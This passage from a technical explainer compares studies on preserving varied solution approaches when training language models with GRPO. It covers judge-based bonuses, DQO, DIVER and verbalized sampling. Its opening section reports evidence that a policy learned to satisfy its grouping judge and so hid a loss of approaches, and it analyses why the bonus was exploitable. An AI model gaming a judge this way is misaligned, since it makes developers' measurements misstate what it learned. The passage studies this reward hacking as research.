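| With smoothed square root | 1.50 | 1.79 | 64.3 |
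| With $1/n$ | 1.49 | 1.71 | 66.2 |

Before training, GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than the Qwen judge did. In the run with the $1/\sqrt n$ bonus, the Qwen judge was counting more within the first few steps. By the end of that run, coverage had fallen 38% by GPT-5.2's count but only 18% by the Qwen judge's.

The reversal is good evidence that the policy learned to satisfy the Qwen judge, but the apparent gain was small. Variety as measured by the Qwen judge was about the same after training with the bonus as after ordinary GRPO, and slightly lower in one case. If the policy was exploiting the judge, the main effect was to hide a loss of approaches.

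The way the bonus enters the reward may have made it easier to exploit. Suppose all eight rollouts are correct and the judge puts seven in one group and one in another. The bonus makes their rewards differ, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the lone solution gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, however small the bonus is. If the lone solution is ordinary casework in odd notation, training strongly reinforces the odd notation. Hu and colleagues' method gives all eight an advantage of zero. It can also reward a misgrouped solution when some rollouts are wrong, but it never raises an advantage above its ordinary value.

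Unlike the weighting, an added bonus could offset a judge's bias. In the example with six casework solutions and two nine-cube arguments, the $1/\sqrt n$ bonus is 0.41 for casework and 0.71 for the nine-cube argument, so multiplying the bonus by about a third would cancel a gap of 0.1 in the judge's scores. But the developer would have to know the size of the gap, and training would still reward the policy for satisfying the judge that does the grouping.

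### How far the two studies conflict

Both groups trained on MATH problems with eight rollouts per problem and a very weak KL penalty, so their opposite conclusions may seem surprising. The main differences are these:

| | Hu and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Three tuned models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | One base model, 3 billion parameters |
| Judge during training | Larger model, 32 to 72 billion parameters | Qwen model, 35 billion parameters |
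| Use of the groups | Shrinks the advantages of common approaches | Adds a bonus to correct solutions |
| Effect when all rollouts are correct | None | Favors the smallest groups |
| Count of approaches | Human methods found in 32 attempts | Groups among 16 correct solutions |
| Count compared with | Model before training | Model before training and ordinary GRPO |

The results hardly conflict. Hu and colleagues found that their method solved more problems over many attempts than ordinary GRPO did. In Lee and colleagues' runs, the bonus left pass@32 about the same or slightly higher, while the number of approaches fell. A policy can therefore do as well or better over repeated attempts while using fewer approaches, and Hu and colleagues' better scores do not rule this out for their models.

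The disagreement is about whether a judge can preserve a variety of approaches by rewarding rare ones. Lee and colleagues measured this better, because they compared their models with ordinary GRPO and used an outside judge. But their negative result covers only one small model and one way of adding the reward. A larger policy may have more distinct approaches to preserve, and Hu and colleagues' weighting may be harder to exploit. Counting the approaches in equal numbers of correct solutions from Hu and colleagues' models, with and without the weighting, would do much to settle the question.

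### Rewarding different wording

Developers can measure variety automatically instead of using a judge. Lee and colleagues tested two such methods. DQO gives a group of rollouts a higher reward when their embeddings point in more varied directions. DIVER, from *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, adds a bonus to each correct solution. One version of the bonus measures how little the solution's wording overlaps with that of the other rollouts. Another measures the share of the solution's equations that appear in none of the other rollouts.

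The results below are averages over three runs with the 3-billion-parameter model, which started with a coverage of 2.30.

| Training | Accuracy on first attempt | Approach coverage | Standard deviation of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.4% | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| DQO | 25.8% | 1.69 | 0.14 |
| DIVER, wording | 28.8% | 1.61 | 0.09 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3% | 1.75 | 0.12 |

None of the methods clearly preserved more approaches than ordinary GRPO. In single runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, all three ended with fewer approaches than GRPO, at 1.51 to 1.57 compared with 1.76. DQO kept more than GRPO in a longer run of the smaller model, 1.59 compared with 1.45. However, its accuracy was lower, at 25.9% compared with 31.4%, so it may have kept more approaches only because it learned less.

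DIVER did succeed at what it rewards, since the variety of wording rose between steps 25 and 100. To find out where the increase came from, Lee and colleagues separated pairs of solutions that share an approach from pairs that don't. If a fraction $s$ of pairs share an approach, and the average text distance is $d_{\text{same}}$ for those pairs and $d_{\text{diff}}$ for the rest, the total is

$$D = s\,d_{\text{same}} + (1-s)\,d_{\text{diff}}.$$

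The total can rise because the solutions within either kind of pair differ more, or because more pairs use different approaches. In an invented example, $s$ rises from 0.6 to 0.7, $d_{\text{same}}$ from 0.40 to 0.55 and $d_{\text{diff}}$ from 0.60 to 0.65. The total rises from 0.48 to 0.58 even though more pairs now share an approach. Nearly all the increase comes from solutions that use the same approach in more varied words.

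In the real data, 80.6% of the increase came from greater variation among solutions that used the same approach. The equations followed a similar pattern. Rewriting a familiar argument is probably much easier for a policy than finding a different one, so rewarding both equally will mostly lead to more rewriting.

### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling requires no training. The user asks a model for several answers in a single response, each with its probability, instead of asking for one answer several times. Zhang and colleagues typically request five, because quality drops when the list is too long, and repeat the request until they have enough. In one variation, the model reasons before it writes the list. In another, the user asks for further answers in the same conversation.

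They explain that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to each request. If a user asks for one joke about coffee, the model gives the most typical one, but if the user asks for five, it gives different jokes because a typical list contains different jokes. Asking for probabilities should add more variety, because a typical answer would then resemble the spread of responses in the model's original training text. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the average over ten trials closely matched how often the states appear in a large collection of web text. When they asked for one state at a time, the model kept naming a few, such as California and Texas.

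In creative writing, verbalized sampling made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, and it recovered about two-thirds of the diversity the model had before tuning. It did not reduce factual accuracy. These results suggest that tuned models can still produce many responses they rarely give in response to direct requests.

It is uncertain whether this method extends to derivations. Zhang and colleagues tested it in mathematics by using it to write more varied training data, which improved another model's results on math problems. That doesn't show that a model will solve one problem in more ways. Five full proofs in one response would also be very long. It might work better to request five short plans and then carry out each one separately, much as Lee and colleagues did when they had GPT-4o-mini write its own plans.

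Zhang and colleagues suggest that the method could also help a policy explore during reinforcement learning. Asking for a list of plans could turn up rare approaches far more often than sampling a small group of rollouts. But if training reinforces a rare approach only when the prompt asks for a list, the policy may still choose casework when a user just asks for an answer. Developers would also have to train the policy to give the unusual solution in response to ordinary requests, and a judge that marked that solution down would still discourage it.
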